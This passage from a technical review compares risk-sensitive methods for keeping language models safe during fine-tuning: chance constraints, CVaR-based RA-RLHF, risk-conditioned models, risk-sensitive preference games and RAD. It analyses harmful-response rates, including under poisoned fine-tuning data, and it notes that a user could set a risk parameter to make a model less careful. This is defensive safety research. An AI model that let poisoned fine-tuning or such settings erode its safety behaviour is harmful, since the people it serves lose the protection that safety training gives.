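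To measure harm, they generated responses to 700 held-out harmful prompts. A classifier estimated the probability that each response was harmful in each of several categories, and a response counted as harmful if the highest probability exceeded 0.4. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, with task accuracy on 200 test questions in brackets. The results after task training are averages over three seeds. The last column shows whichever of the seven rival defenses in the main comparison produced the fewest harmful responses.

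| Model and task | Before the task | No defense | Chance constraint | Lowest rival |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 4B, SST-2 | 35.0 (94.0) | 54.6 (97.3) | 34.0 (95.7) | SafeLoRA 36.3 (95.2) |
| Qwen 4B, AG News | 35.0 (89.0) | 54.5 (89.0) | 34.0 (92.7) | SafeLoRA 35.8 (89.8) |
| Qwen 4B, GSM8K | 35.0 (17.0) | 63.7 (63.3) | 36.0 (26.7) | AsFT 34.8 (13.8) |
| Qwen 9B, SST-2 | 54.6 (98.0) | 67.0 (98.0) | 53.9 (95.7) | AsFT 52.9 (97.2) |
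| Qwen 9B, AG News | 54.6 (85.5) | 67.2 (90.3) | 53.6 (90.2) | SafeLoRA 50.9 (88.5) |
| Qwen 9B, GSM8K | 54.6 (25.0) | 68.1 (30.0) | 54.8 (32.5) | SafeLoRA 50.1 (25.8) |
| Llama 8B, SST-2 | 78.6 (83.0) | 91.0 (99.5) | 77.6 (98.5) | SafeLoRA 79.4 (87.8) |
| Llama 8B, AG News | 78.6 (85.0) | 91.5 (98.0) | 78.5 (92.8) | SafeLoRA 79.0 (91.0) |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 78.6 (17.5) | 89.4 (35.5) | 79.4 (26.8) | SafeLoRA 77.8 (17.3) |

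AsFT penalizes updates that stray from the direction in which safety training moved the model. SafeLoRA adjusts the finished weights after training.

The chance-constrained method kept the share of harmful responses within about one percentage point of its starting level in all nine cases, while training without a defense raised it by 11 to 29 points. On SST-2 with Qwen 4B, increasing the poisoned part of the data from 5% to 50% raised the harmful share from 31.1% to 34.0% with the method and from 42.5% to 54.6% without a defense. Each training step took about twice as long with the method.

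Entesari and Fazlyab's approach had the lowest share of harmful responses in only four of the nine cases, although they write that it "consistently outperforms the baselines". It led those four by at most 2.3 points, and its standard deviation across seeds was 3.2 points for Qwen 4B on SST-2. On SST-2 with Qwen 9B, AsFT and SafeLoRA were slightly safer and more accurate.

The constraint limited accuracy gains on GSM8K. Undefended training raised Qwen 4B's accuracy from 17.0% to 63.3%, while the constrained model reached only 26.7%, below the 28.0% that the original model scored before any of this training. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that the fair comparison is with methods that also keep harm near its starting level. Two that did so, SafeLoRA and AsFT, scored below 14%. But a developer might accept slightly more harm for much higher accuracy. With 5% of the data poisoned, a defense called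 SafeGrad reached 62.3% accuracy with 41.5% harmful responses, while the constrained model reached 39.5% accuracy with 38.6% harmful responses.

Low accuracy may not be unique to those rivals, either. An appendix compares the original method with a Lagrange-multiplier algorithm that enforces the same constraint. With the original method, Qwen 4B scored only 14.0% on GSM8K and gave 30.3% harmful responses. With the multiplier algorithm, it scored 15.5% and gave 38.0% harmful responses. The original method's harmful share was also 2.2 points lower on AG News, and the two methods were nearly equal on SST-2.

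### Did the constraint preserve safety?

A constraint on degradation only limits how much worse a model gets than its reference model, which may itself be unsafe. Llama gave harmful responses to 55.3% of the test prompts as released and to 78.6% after the researchers' own safety training. For Qwen 9B the share rose from 43.4% to 54.6%, and only Qwen 4B became safer. A method that holds Llama at 78.6% meets its constraint, but the model still answers most harmful requests.

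The constraint did not preserve the lower harmful shares of safer reference models. Antibody, a defense that changes both the safety training and the later task training, produced reference models with harmful shares of 20.4% for Qwen 4B, 22.4% for Qwen 9B and 42.6% for Llama. Fine-tuning these models with the constraint raised the harmful share by 12 to 22 points in all nine cases. Qwen 4B ended at 37.8% on SST-2, worse than the 34.0% it reached from the less safe reference. However, the combination gave the lowest harmful share on GSM8K for each model. Antibody's complete method had a lower harmful share than the constraint with the standard reference in eight of the nine cases.

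Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the loss on the safety examples does not fully capture the safety that Antibody adds, and that the safer reference may need a smaller $\tau$, which they did not try. The first explanation points to a general weakness of the constraint, which measures the probability of fixed texts. Any one long response has a tiny probability, so a model can keep that probability constant while moving probability from other safe answers to harmful ones.

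Compensation can also happen within a single response, because its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose the opening words of a refusal become 20 times less likely, which adds 3 to the degradation. If each of the next 100 tokens gains 0.03 in log-probability, the total degradation is zero, so the constraint doesn't detect that the model now rarely begins the refusal.

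Results in the tail were also mixed. For Qwen 9B, the 90th percentile of the classifier's harm probability rose from 0.78 before training on the task to between 0.82 and 0.86 after constrained training. For Qwen 4B on GSM8K, SafeLoRA and AsFT had lower 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles than the constrained model.

### The comparison with an average is missing

*Beyond Average Safety* mainly argues that developers should limit how often safety degrades instead of how much it degrades on average, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices test this directly. The rival defenses differ from the method in many ways, and no run applies the same corrected update to a plain average of $\Delta_i$. Such a run, with the limit tuned to give the same task accuracy, would show whether ignoring improvements matters. Entesari and Fazlyab also do not report what share of the safety examples were above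 the threshold after training, so readers cannot tell whether the trained models met the chance constraint.

On SST-2 with Qwen 4B, they changed $\tau$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ one at a time and concluded that the method is robust, but the partial-moment formula shows how different the resulting constraints are. Reducing the slope from 10 to 1 moves the target from 0 to −0.9 and raises the limit to 0.05. The average log-probability of the safe responses must then rise by at least 0.85, which more than doubles the probability of a typical one. This requires further safety training instead of preventing degradation. The harmful share was 30.3% and the 99th percentile was 0.902, compared with 32.0% and 0.930 for the standard settings. These differences are small, and the table doesn't report variation between seeds, but they don't suggest that the method works because of a threshold for acceptable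 degradation.

### Constraints on what the model generates

Entesari and Fazlyab propose, as future work, scoring the model's own responses with a reward model. The policy would then determine how often violations occur, so the policy-gradient identity would apply to the indicator itself and the ramp would be optional. In *Beyond Expectations*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) already train on generated responses and constrain chosen quantiles of the reward by changing the reward that RLHF maximizes. They report better results in the targeted tails on conversation and coding tasks while maintaining overall performance.

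A developer can also apply a chance constraint after training. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) describes a system that samples several answers to one prompt and returns an answer only if the estimated rate of false or invalid answers is reliably below a limit, and otherwise abstains. This gives a guarantee for each prompt, but a low limit requires many samples. With the paper's confidence bound, certifying a rate below 5% with 95% confidence takes about 1,200 answers with no violations. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that steers the choice of tokens and aims for a probability of safety close to one. It reached safety rates of 91.04% with Alpaca-7B and 100% with a model from the Safe RLHF team.

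The high-confidence method of Chittepu and colleagues limits the chance that training returns a model whose average cost is too high, rather than the share of harmful responses.

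## Risk-Averse RLHF: training on the worst fraction of responses

Unlike a chance constraint, CVaR accounts for how severe violations are, because it averages the outcomes within the worst fraction $\alpha$. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) used CVaR to train language models in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* and called the method Risk-Averse RLHF (RA-RLHF). They objected to the average-cost limit in Safe RLHF because it allows safety compensation and requires a second preference model. RA-RLHF needs only a reward model, so the worst outcomes are now those with the lowest rewards.

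### Keeping the lowest-scoring responses

Each iteration has four steps:

1. The policy generates responses to a batch of $B$ sampled prompts.
2. The reward model scores the responses.
3. The algorithm keeps the $B_0$ responses with the lowest scores and discards the rest.
4. PPO updates the policy and its critic on the kept responses, with the usual KL penalty. A controller also adjusts the weight of that penalty, using the same responses.

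A model trained only on its worst responses from the start might never learn what a good response looks like. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore first fine-tune the model on positive or non-toxic text, then keep the whole batch for the first $i_0$ iterations of RLHF. After that, the fraction they keep shrinks linearly, reaching $\alpha$ after a share $\rho$ of the training run.

Suppose a run has 200 iterations and batches of 100, with $i_0=30$, $\rho=0.95$ and $\alpha=40\%$. The algorithm keeps all 100 responses up to iteration 30, 70 at iteration 110, and 40 from iteration 190 onward. All four schedules the paper compares use $\rho=0.95$, so the policy trains at its nominal risk level for only the last 5% of the run.

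### How the selection departs from the CVaR gradient

The exact CVaR gradient weights each response in the tail by its reward minus the $\alpha$-quantile. This weight is never positive, so the gradient pushes down the probability of every response below the quantile. RA-RLHF instead applies the ordinary RLHF update to the tail, which compares each reward with the critic's prediction. The critic also trains on the tail, so it learns the tail's average reward.

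Suppose ten equally likely responses to one prompt have rewards of −3, −2, −1, 0 and six values above 0, and the algorithm keeps the worst 40%. The quantile is 0 and the critic predicts −1.5. The table leaves out the KL penalty, PPO's clipping and the constant factor $1/\alpha$. A positive number in the table means the response becomes more likely.

| Reward | Exact CVaR, minus average | RA-RLHF |
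|---:|---:|---:|
| −3 | −2.4 | −1.5 |
| −2 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Each of the six above 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The exact gradient moves probability out of the tail, and the six good responses gain as much as the one at the quantile. RA-RLHF instead moves probability from the worst responses to the less bad ones, without directly increasing the probability of the good responses.

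The distortion is smaller when the prompts in a batch vary widely in difficulty. If a prompt is so hard that all its responses fall into the kept fraction, the critic learns the true average for that prompt and the update is the same as in ordinary RLHF. RA-RLHF then works mainly by training more on hard prompts. Liu and colleagues describe its objective as the CVaR of the responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts, but the algorithm ranks responses across the whole batch, so a prompt that the model always answers well may contribute nothing to the update.

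### Blindness to success

The schedule in RA-RLHF comes from *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022). They called it "blindness to success" when an algorithm trains only on the worst outcomes and never learns from the strategies that avoid them.

One example is a maze with a target worth 16 points. Each step deducts one point, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The expected loss to the guard is only 6.4 points, so the short path has the highest average return. The long path avoids the guard, so it is better when the objective is the return in the worst 5% of episodes.

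At the start of training, the worst 5% of episodes are those in which the agent meets the guard or never reaches the target. An episode in which the agent happens to take the long path scores too high to be in this group, so the algorithm discards it. In the experiment, standard CVaR training failed to learn the long path.

Greenberg and colleagues made two changes. They started with the whole batch and gradually narrowed it to the worst fraction, and they sampled difficult conditions, such as episodes with a guard, more often. The learner could then learn from both good and bad strategies under bad conditions. They proved that sampling directly from the tail would cut the variance of the gradient estimate to at most $\alpha$ times its usual value, a reduction of at least 20-fold at $\alpha=5\%$. RA-RLHF adopted the gradual narrowing but not the change in sampling, which for a language model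 would mean drawing more prompts that tend to lead to harmful responses.

### When the worst outcomes tie

The exact CVaR gradient vanishes when more outcomes tie for worst than fit in the tail, as in the earlier variant of model A with 15 responses at +1. A pass-or-fail judge makes such ties common. For example, if it scores safe responses 1 and harmful ones 0, and 25% of the responses are harmful, the 5% quantile is 0 and every response has zero weight in the gradient.

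Greenberg and colleagues call this a tail barrier. Training could in principle get past it by chance, if a batch contained so few failures that its quantile rose to 1. In a batch of 400, that would require fewer than 20 failures when 100 are expected. By their theorem, the probability of this happening even once in a million updates is below one in ten million. In the maze, 90% of episodes under standard CVaR training reached neither the target nor the guard, and so had the same low return.

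RA-RLHF's simplified update has a similar weakness. If all the kept responses have the same score, the critic learns to predict that score, and only the KL penalty still distinguishes the responses. With a pass-or-fail judge, the policy can therefore learn from the difference between safe and harmful responses only while the kept fraction is larger than the share of failures. The classifiers in the RA-RLHF experiments gave continuous scores, which rarely tie. A penalty with a fixed target avoids the problem even with a pass-or-fail judge, because every failure keeps a weight of 1 however many there are.

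### Using the discarded data

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* proposes a way to learn from the whole batch. CVaR equals the average of the VaR over all levels from 0 to $\alpha$, so the paper maximizes a mixture of two expressions for the same quantity:

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) + \omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(G)\big],$$

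where $G$ is the return of an episode, $\beta$ is a level drawn uniformly between 0 and $\alpha$, and $\omega$ is between 0 and 1. The mixture has the same value as the CVaR for every $\omega$, so only the estimate of its gradient changes. The algorithm estimates the gradient of the CVaR term from the worst episodes, as before. For the VaR term, it trains a critic to predict the quantiles of the future return from each state. The quantiles in one state are related to those in the next, so every step of every episode improves the critic, including steps from successful episodes.

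In tasks where risk-averse behavior is easy to recognize, the method substantially outperformed the standard CVaR gradient. It was designed for tasks with many steps and intermediate rewards, but most RLHF gives a reward only once the response is complete, so the critic would have to predict the distribution of final scores from a partial response.

The paper also describes return capping, a 2025 method that treats every return $G$ above a level $q^*$ as $q^*$. The developer has to estimate $q^*$, which is the $\alpha$-quantile of returns under the best policy. Maximizing the average of $\min(G,q^*)$ is the same as minimizing the average of $\max(q^*-G,0)$, because the two add up to the constant $q^*$. Return capping therefore replaces CVaR's moving threshold with a fixed target, which turns the objective into a lower partial moment of order one.

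### Estimation error

A small tail leaves few outcomes to learn from. At $\alpha=5\%$, a batch of 400 responses has 20 in the tail and a batch of 20 has one. Liu and colleagues bound the mean squared error of their CVaR gradient estimates. For small $\alpha$, these bounds grow in proportion to $1/\alpha^2$, so moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% would raise them about a hundredfold.

Investors face the same difficulty. Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2011), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk in Portfolio Optimization*, found that portfolios optimized for CVaR are fragile because of estimation error. The optimization magnifies the error because it favors portfolios whose few worst returns in the sample happened to be mild. Fine-tuning is less exposed to this problem because the policy generates new responses for every batch, so luck in one batch's worst responses does not carry over to the next.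 Estimation error still makes each update less reliable.

### Results with GPT-2 and GPT-J

Chaudhary and colleagues tested RA-RLHF on three text-completion tasks with GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter model that was already old. In one task, the model had to continue the opening of a movie review with positive sentiment. In the other two, it had to write non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia discussion comments (the Jigsaw dataset) and of passages from RealToxicityPrompts.

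The table gives average scores on the worst prompts, with standard deviations over three training seeds in brackets. Higher scores are better. Quark is a comparison method that trains a model to unlearn unwanted behavior, and its results come from a larger version of GPT-2.

| Task | GPT-2 | After SFT | Quark | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Movie reviews | −2.61 | −2.47 | −2.01 | −1.16 (0.37) | −0.44 (0.51) |
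| Wikipedia comments | 0.35 | 0.53 | 1.52 | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.06 (0.06) |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 1.15 | 2.59 | 2.56 (0.08) | 2.83 (0.05) |

RA-RLHF had the best score on all three tasks. The gains on the toxicity tasks were several times the variation between seeds. The gain on movie reviews was larger but less certain, at about twice its standard error with only three seeds per method.

The method also raised perplexity on movie reviews from 44.3 to 47.4. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The researchers calculated it on a fixed set of positive reviews, so it shows how far the model had drifted from ordinary review text, not whether its completions made sense. One prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, and broke off after "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continued with "was fantastic" and praised the film. This raised the sentiment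 score from −2.99 to 0.69, compared with −1.50 for ordinary RLHF, but the complete review contradicts itself.

The researchers repeated the movie-review test with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, but trained each method with only one seed. On the worst prompts, RA-RLHF scored −1.11 and ordinary RLHF scored −1.51. Perplexity was 23.0 for RA-RLHF and 22.1 for ordinary RLHF. A 24-hour limit on the hardware stopped training after 70% of the data, and the researchers used a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference model because memory was limited.

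Chaudhary and colleagues report that RA-RLHF also beat ordinary RLHF on average reward over all prompts. This is surprising because ordinary RLHF directly maximizes average reward minus a KL penalty, so with equal penalties and complete training, a method that focuses on the tail should not do better on that objective. Either the ordinary runs had not finished improving, or RA-RLHF moved further from its reference model to gain reward. The second explanation fits RA-RLHF's higher perplexity and the comparison of schedules, where reducing $\alpha$ from 40% to 20% raised the reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and the perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. The KL controller doesn't rule out this explanation, because it measures drift only on the kept responses. A fairer test would compare the two methods at the same KL divergence over all prompts.

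### Bad responses or hard prompts

The scores in the table above are each model's average over a fixed set of tail prompts, not estimates of CVaR over responses. The researchers chose the tail by scoring the prompts before any model had continued them. For movie reviews, it contained the prompts that scored −2.5 or lower, and for the toxicity tasks, those that scored 5 or lower.

This measures performance on hard prompts, so it can miss rare failures on easy ones. Suppose a test has 90 easy prompts and 10 hard ones. Model X scores 3 on every easy prompt and 0 on every hard one. Model Y scores 1 on every hard prompt and 3 on 85 of the easy ones, but gives vicious answers to the other five, each scored −20. On the hard prompts, Y averages 1 and X averages 0. On each model's worst 10% of responses, X averages 0 and Y averages −9.5.

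A fixed set of prompts has the advantage of testing every model on the same inputs. But a better score may come from more training on hard prompts, and ordinary RLHF might produce the same gain if its training data included more of them. The experiments do not include that comparison.

### One model for many risk levels

RA-RLHF fixes $\alpha$ before training, so a developer who wants a more cautious version has to train another model. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues published Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning, which trains one model for a range of $\alpha$ values and lets the user choose one when generating a response. Each training step draws a value of $\alpha$ at random and updates the policy to raise the CVaR at that level.

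Writing the risk level in the prompt, the most direct method, gave limited control over the model. The researchers had more success changing the model's parameters. They added five small sets of adjustments to the attention layers, and a small network that converts $\alpha$ into the weights for mixing them. This increased the parameter count by 1.05% and the training time by 8%. Using one set instead of five lowered average performance on the safety task by 7.6%, while using 16 improved it by only 0.4%.

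The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a model smaller than GPT-2. The researchers trained at levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tested at the levels in between. The table shows results on the safety task, which used prompts and a cost model from the Safe RLHF team. The scores are CVaRs of the cost with its sign reversed, so higher means safer. They are averaged over five seeds, with standard deviations between 0.16 and 0.23.

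| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RA-RLHF, trained at 10% | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| RA-RLHF, trained at 90% | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| RA-RLHF, a separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned, one model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The single model came within 0.04 of the separately trained ones at every level. Another language model, Gemma 4, also judged the responses for safety and preferred the separate RA-RLHF models in 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons on this task. The single model is therefore slightly worse but more flexible. Mixing the outputs of two RA-RLHF models trained at nearby levels worked less well, with a score of 7.20 on the worst 20%. Such a mixture cannot assign high probability to a response that has low probability under both models, even if that response is the best compromise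 between them.

Liu and colleagues also ran their own algorithm separately at each level, so that it used as many models as RA-RLHF but optimized CVaR differently. It did better than RA-RLHF in most cases, so the most direct evidence suggests that RA-RLHF's simplified selection makes its results worse.

In the table, the model trained on the worst 10% of responses beat the one trained on the worst 90% even when the test covered the worst 80%, where the second model should have had the advantage. The same happened on RealToxicityPrompts. The expected trade-off between performance on the worst responses and performance on the rest appeared only on movie reviews, where the model trained at 10% scored 0.79 and the one trained at 90% scored 0.89. On the other two tasks, a small $\alpha$ seems to have improved training in general instead of shifting performance toward the worst responses.

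All of these scores are far on the safe side of zero. Even the weakest model in the table had an average cost of −5.57 on its worst fifth of responses. The models may therefore differ mostly in how safe their already harmless responses were, which does not affect a partial moment with a target of zero. Safe responses can also offset harmful ones inside the tail, so the scores do not show how many responses were harmful, as the share of responses with a cost above zero would have done.

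The user still has to choose $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues found no generally accepted procedure for choosing it in any field that uses CVaR, and they warn that someone could select a high $\alpha$ to make a model less careful. For high-stakes uses, they recommend that developers restrict users to a validated range.

### Risk-sensitive preference games

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, apply risk measures to Nash learning from human feedback, which uses a preference model instead of a reward model. The model and a copy of itself answer the same prompt, and the preference model estimates the probability that people would prefer one answer to the other. The goal is a policy that no other policy can beat on average, with a KL penalty for drifting from the reference model.

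The paper, published in May 2026, replaces the average over the opponent's answers with a risk measure. At the equilibrium, each response has a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\rho(y)/\beta},$$

where $\rho(y)$ is the risk-adjusted probability that $y$ wins against an answer from the same policy. Suppose response A wins with probability 0.6 against every opposing answer. Response B wins with probability 0.9 against three quarters of them and 0.1 against the rest. B has the higher average, 0.7, but on the worst quarter its average is 0.1 and A's is 0.6. If $\beta=0.1$ and the reference model considers the two equally likely, ordinary training makes B 2.7 times as likely as A, while CVaR at 25% makes A about 150 times as likely as B.

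The tail in this method consists of the opposing answers that are hardest to beat, not the model's own most harmful responses, so the method controls harm only to the extent that the preference model penalizes it.

A risk measure normally breaks the symmetry of such a game, so the developer would have to train two models. Horwitz and colleagues prove that one model is enough if the measure is translation-invariant, as CVaR is. Their definition also requires the measure to fall when payoffs rise. This contradicts translation invariance, under which raising every payoff by one raises the measure by one. The requirement probably contains a sign error, since their worked example uses the ordinary CVaR of the lower tail.

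Risk estimates based on a few sampled answers can also be biased. Their algorithm keeps a running estimate of the bias and subtracts it. In a small numerical game with 15 samples per step, this correction reduced the squared error about 50-fold.

They then fine-tuned language models on preference data from the Safe RLHF team, using either CVaR or entropic risk, which is a soft minimum like the one in RVPO. A parameter $\tau$ controls how strongly entropic risk emphasizes the worst outcomes. They compared the resulting models with five variants of the starting model and three unrelated models. A model won a comparison only if a judge preferred its response and the cost model also rated that response safer.

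The next table shows, in percentage points, how each form of risk changed the win rate on the worst quarter of prompts compared with the best model trained on the average. Conflict prompts are those where helpfulness and safety favor different responses. Extragradient is a training algorithm that takes a trial step before each update.

| Training objective | Random prompts | Conflict | Most severe | Low severity | Average |
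|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Entropic, $\tau=5$ | +2.1 | +3.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 | +0.7 |
| Entropic, $\tau=10$ | +6.6 | +6.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 | +5.0 |
| Entropic, $\tau=5$, extragradient | +6.3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −4.7 | +0.2 |
| CVaR, worst 25% | +6.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +2.0 |
| CVaR, worst 12.5% | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 | +0.3 |

Seven of the 20 changes are negative, although Horwitz and colleagues write that risk-trained objectives "consistently improve the tail". Only entropic risk with $\tau=10$ improved the tail on all four sets of prompts. Training on the narrower CVaR tail did worse than training on the wider one in every comparison, which is consistent with a small tail being hard to estimate.

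With 100 samples per evaluation, the worst quarter contains about 25 prompts and the worst eighth only 12 or 13. On the worst eighth of random prompts, the win rate was 37.1% (standard deviation 9.5 points) for entropic risk with $\tau=10$ and 27.1% (standard deviation 12.3 points) for the average-trained baseline. As in the RA-RLHF experiments, this tail consists of prompts, but here the researchers selected them by each model's own win rate, so different models can have different prompts in their tails.

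The baselines may also have had less information. Their label, $k=1$, suggests that their training compared each response with one sampled opponent, whereas estimating a tail takes several. The researchers also trained average-based models with $K=8$, but the tail comparisons above don't include them, so extra samples could explain part of the improvement. The main results also don't compare the method with RA-RLHF, so they don't show whether a tail of difficult opponents protects better than a tail of low-scoring responses.

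## RAD: comparing whole distributions of cost

The mean, CVaR and VaR differ only in how much weight they put on each quantile of the cost. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a training method that lets the developer choose these weights. They used it to compare all three measures on the same language model.

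RAD compares the costs of the new model's responses with those of a reference model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, quantile by quantile. If every quantile of the new model's cost is at or below the reference's, the new model is at least as safe at every possible target. This condition is first-degree stochastic dominance with the sign changed for costs.

### Weighting the quantiles

If $Q(q)$ is the quantile of the cost at level $q$, a weighted average of the quantiles is

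$$\rho_w(C) = \int_0^1 w(q)\,Q(q)\,dq.$$

Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that such an average is coherent exactly when the weights are never negative, add up to one and never fall as outcomes get worse. Averages that meet these conditions are called spectral risk measures. They include the mean and CVaR, but not VaR, because VaR gives no weight to outcomes worse than its quantile.

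The table shows the weightings that Chittepu and colleagues tested, with the share of the weight that falls on the worst tenth of responses.

| Weighting | $w(q)$ | Weight on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---:|
| Uniform (mean) | $1$ | 10% |
| Wang | Rises slowly with $q$ | 14% |
| Linear | $2q$ | 19% |
| Power | $3q^2$ | 27% |
| Exponential | Proportional to $e^{3q}$ | 27% |
| VaR, smoothed | Bell curve around $q=0.9$ | 41% |
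| CVaR | 10 for $q\ge0.9$, otherwise 0 | 100% |

The VaR version is an approximation because the researchers replaced the single quantile with a bell curve of width 0.1. If that width is the standard deviation, 19% of the weight lies below the 80th percentile.

### The constraint counts only improvements

RAD maximizes the reward, with the usual KL penalty, subject to

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q),\,0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

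where $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $Q_\theta$ are the cost quantiles of the reference and the new model. Each quantile that improved adds to the total, and each quantile that got worse adds zero. The constraint therefore sets a minimum for the total improvement without subtracting any deterioration. This is the reverse of a downside-only measure, which would count the deterioration and ignore the improvement.

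Suppose the weights are uniform, $\kappa=1$, and each model gives 100 responses.

| Model | 90 responses | 10 responses | Mean cost | Improvement counted | Deterioration ignored |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference | −1 | +1 | −0.8 | | |
| D | −3 | +8 | −1.9 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| E | −3 | +20 | −0.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Both new models meet the constraint, although their harmful responses are far worse than the reference's. A limit on average cost would exclude Model E, whose mean rises, but not Model D, whose mean falls by 1.1.

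Chittepu and colleagues prove that the fall in the risk measure equals the total improvement minus the total deterioration. With uniform weights, any model that lowers the mean cost by $\kappa$ therefore meets RAD's constraint, but a model can also meet it without lowering the mean, so the constraint is looser than the average-cost limit it replaces.

CVaR weighting would reject both D and E, because their worst tenth got worse. But the same gap exists inside the tail. Suppose the ten worst responses of a reference model each have a cost of 4, and a new model lowers nine of them to 0 and raises the tenth to 50. The improvement counted is 3.6, even though the CVaR rises from 4 to 5.

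The paper shows that the risk measure falls by at least $\kappa$ if no quantile gets worse. If some do, it still falls as long as the total deterioration, which the researchers call the reverse violation, is smaller than $\kappa$. They write that the reverse violation shrinks during training and typically approaches zero near convergence, but readers cannot check this because the results give only the improvement minus the deterioration. A developer who wanted dominance could limit the deterioration directly by requiring the average of $\max(Q_\theta-Q_{\mathrm{ref}},0)$ to stay close to zero.

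The constraint compares the fine-tuned model's cost distribution with a reference's, so adding a constant to every cost score leaves the gaps between their quantiles unchanged. The constraint therefore works even if the cost model's zero point is arbitrary, but the safety it guarantees depends on how safe the reference was.

### Optimal transport and the gradient

Optimal transport studies how to turn one distribution into another at the lowest total transport cost. Suppose a developer pairs each of the new model's responses with one of the reference's, and sets the pair's transport cost to $y-x$ if the reference response's cost $y$ is higher than the new response's cost $x$, and to zero otherwise. Pairing the responses in order of cost minimizes the total transport cost, and the resulting average per pair is the improvement in RAD's constraint with uniform weights. *Distributional Preference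 Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024) had already used this result to make the rewards of preferred responses dominate those of rejected ones.

The penalty has a kink wherever two paired costs are equal, so it has no gradient there. Chittepu and colleagues smooth it with an entropy term, which spreads each response's weight over several pairings. They compute the smoothed pairing with Sinkhorn iterations, which repeatedly rescale the rows and columns of a matrix until they sum to the required totals.

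They also need to know how each quantile moves when the policy changes. If $F_\theta(t)$ is the share of responses with a cost of at most $t$, and $f_\theta(t)$ is the density of costs there, the gradient of a quantile $Q$ is

$$\nabla_\theta Q = -\frac{\nabla_\theta F_\theta(t)}{f_\theta(t)}\bigg|_{t=Q}.$$

The density is hard to estimate, so RAD leaves it out. The idea comes from *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Li, Ruan and Geng (2025) argue there that the density is always positive and so does not change the gradient's direction. That holds for the single quantile they constrain, but RAD adds up the gradients of many quantiles, and leaving out a different density for each changes their relative weights. Costs in the tail are usually sparse, so dividing by the density would have raised the weight of the tail quantiles most.

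As a result, the penalty on a response depends on its rank rather than its severity. In RAD's formula, a response gets a bonus equal to the total weight of the improved quantiles at or above its own cost. The table compares this with the exact gradient of the mean cost for five equally likely responses, assuming every quantile has improved and the weights are uniform. A positive number means training makes the response less likely.

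| Cost | Exact mean, minus average | RAD, minus average |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −10 | −10.6 | −0.4 |
| −6 | −6.6 | −0.2 |
| −2 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 19.4 | 0.4 |

If the last response had a cost of 200 instead of 20, RAD's column would stay the same. Using ranks prevents one extreme score from dominating an update, but it also discards the difference between a bad response and a catastrophic one. With CVaR weighting, the penalty rises with rank from the 90th percentile upward, whereas an exact VaR would give every response beyond that percentile the same penalty, as in Roy's rule but with a moving threshold. Severity still affects the multiplier $\lambda$, which rises while the total improvement is below $\kappa$.

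Ignoring deterioration also weakens the gradient. If every quantile in the worst tenth became clearly worse than the reference's, the CVaR-weighted cost term would be almost zero for every response, so raising $\lambda$ would do little to correct the problem.

### Seven weightings on one model

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to follow instructions, then trained reward and cost models on BeaverTails. They trained a separate policy for each weighting, whereas Liu and colleagues used a single risk-conditioned model for different levels of CVaR. They ran every method with three random seeds. They set $\kappa$ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF an average-cost limit of −10 because the reference's mean cost was close to zero.

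The next table compares each weighting with Safe RLHF, with standard deviations across seeds in brackets. The second column gives the share of responses to BeaverTails test prompts that the cost model rated safe. The third and fourth columns show how much lower the policy's risk was than Safe RLHF's, first by mean cost and then by the measure the policy was trained on. Negative numbers mean Safe RLHF had lower risk. The paper calls these figures dominance differences and does not normalize them, so they are not in cost points. Safe RLHF improved on the reference by 138.5 on the scale of the mean-cost column.

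| Weighting | Rated safe | Advantage in mean cost | Advantage in own measure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniform | 92% (5) | 7.9 (11.2) | 7.9 (11.2) |
| VaR | 88% (10) | −66.1 (46.7) | −3.0 (10.9) |
| CVaR | 97% (0) | −12.5 (2.8) | 56.6 (10.4) |
| Linear | 94% (3) | −7.3 (7.6) | −0.5 (11.6) |
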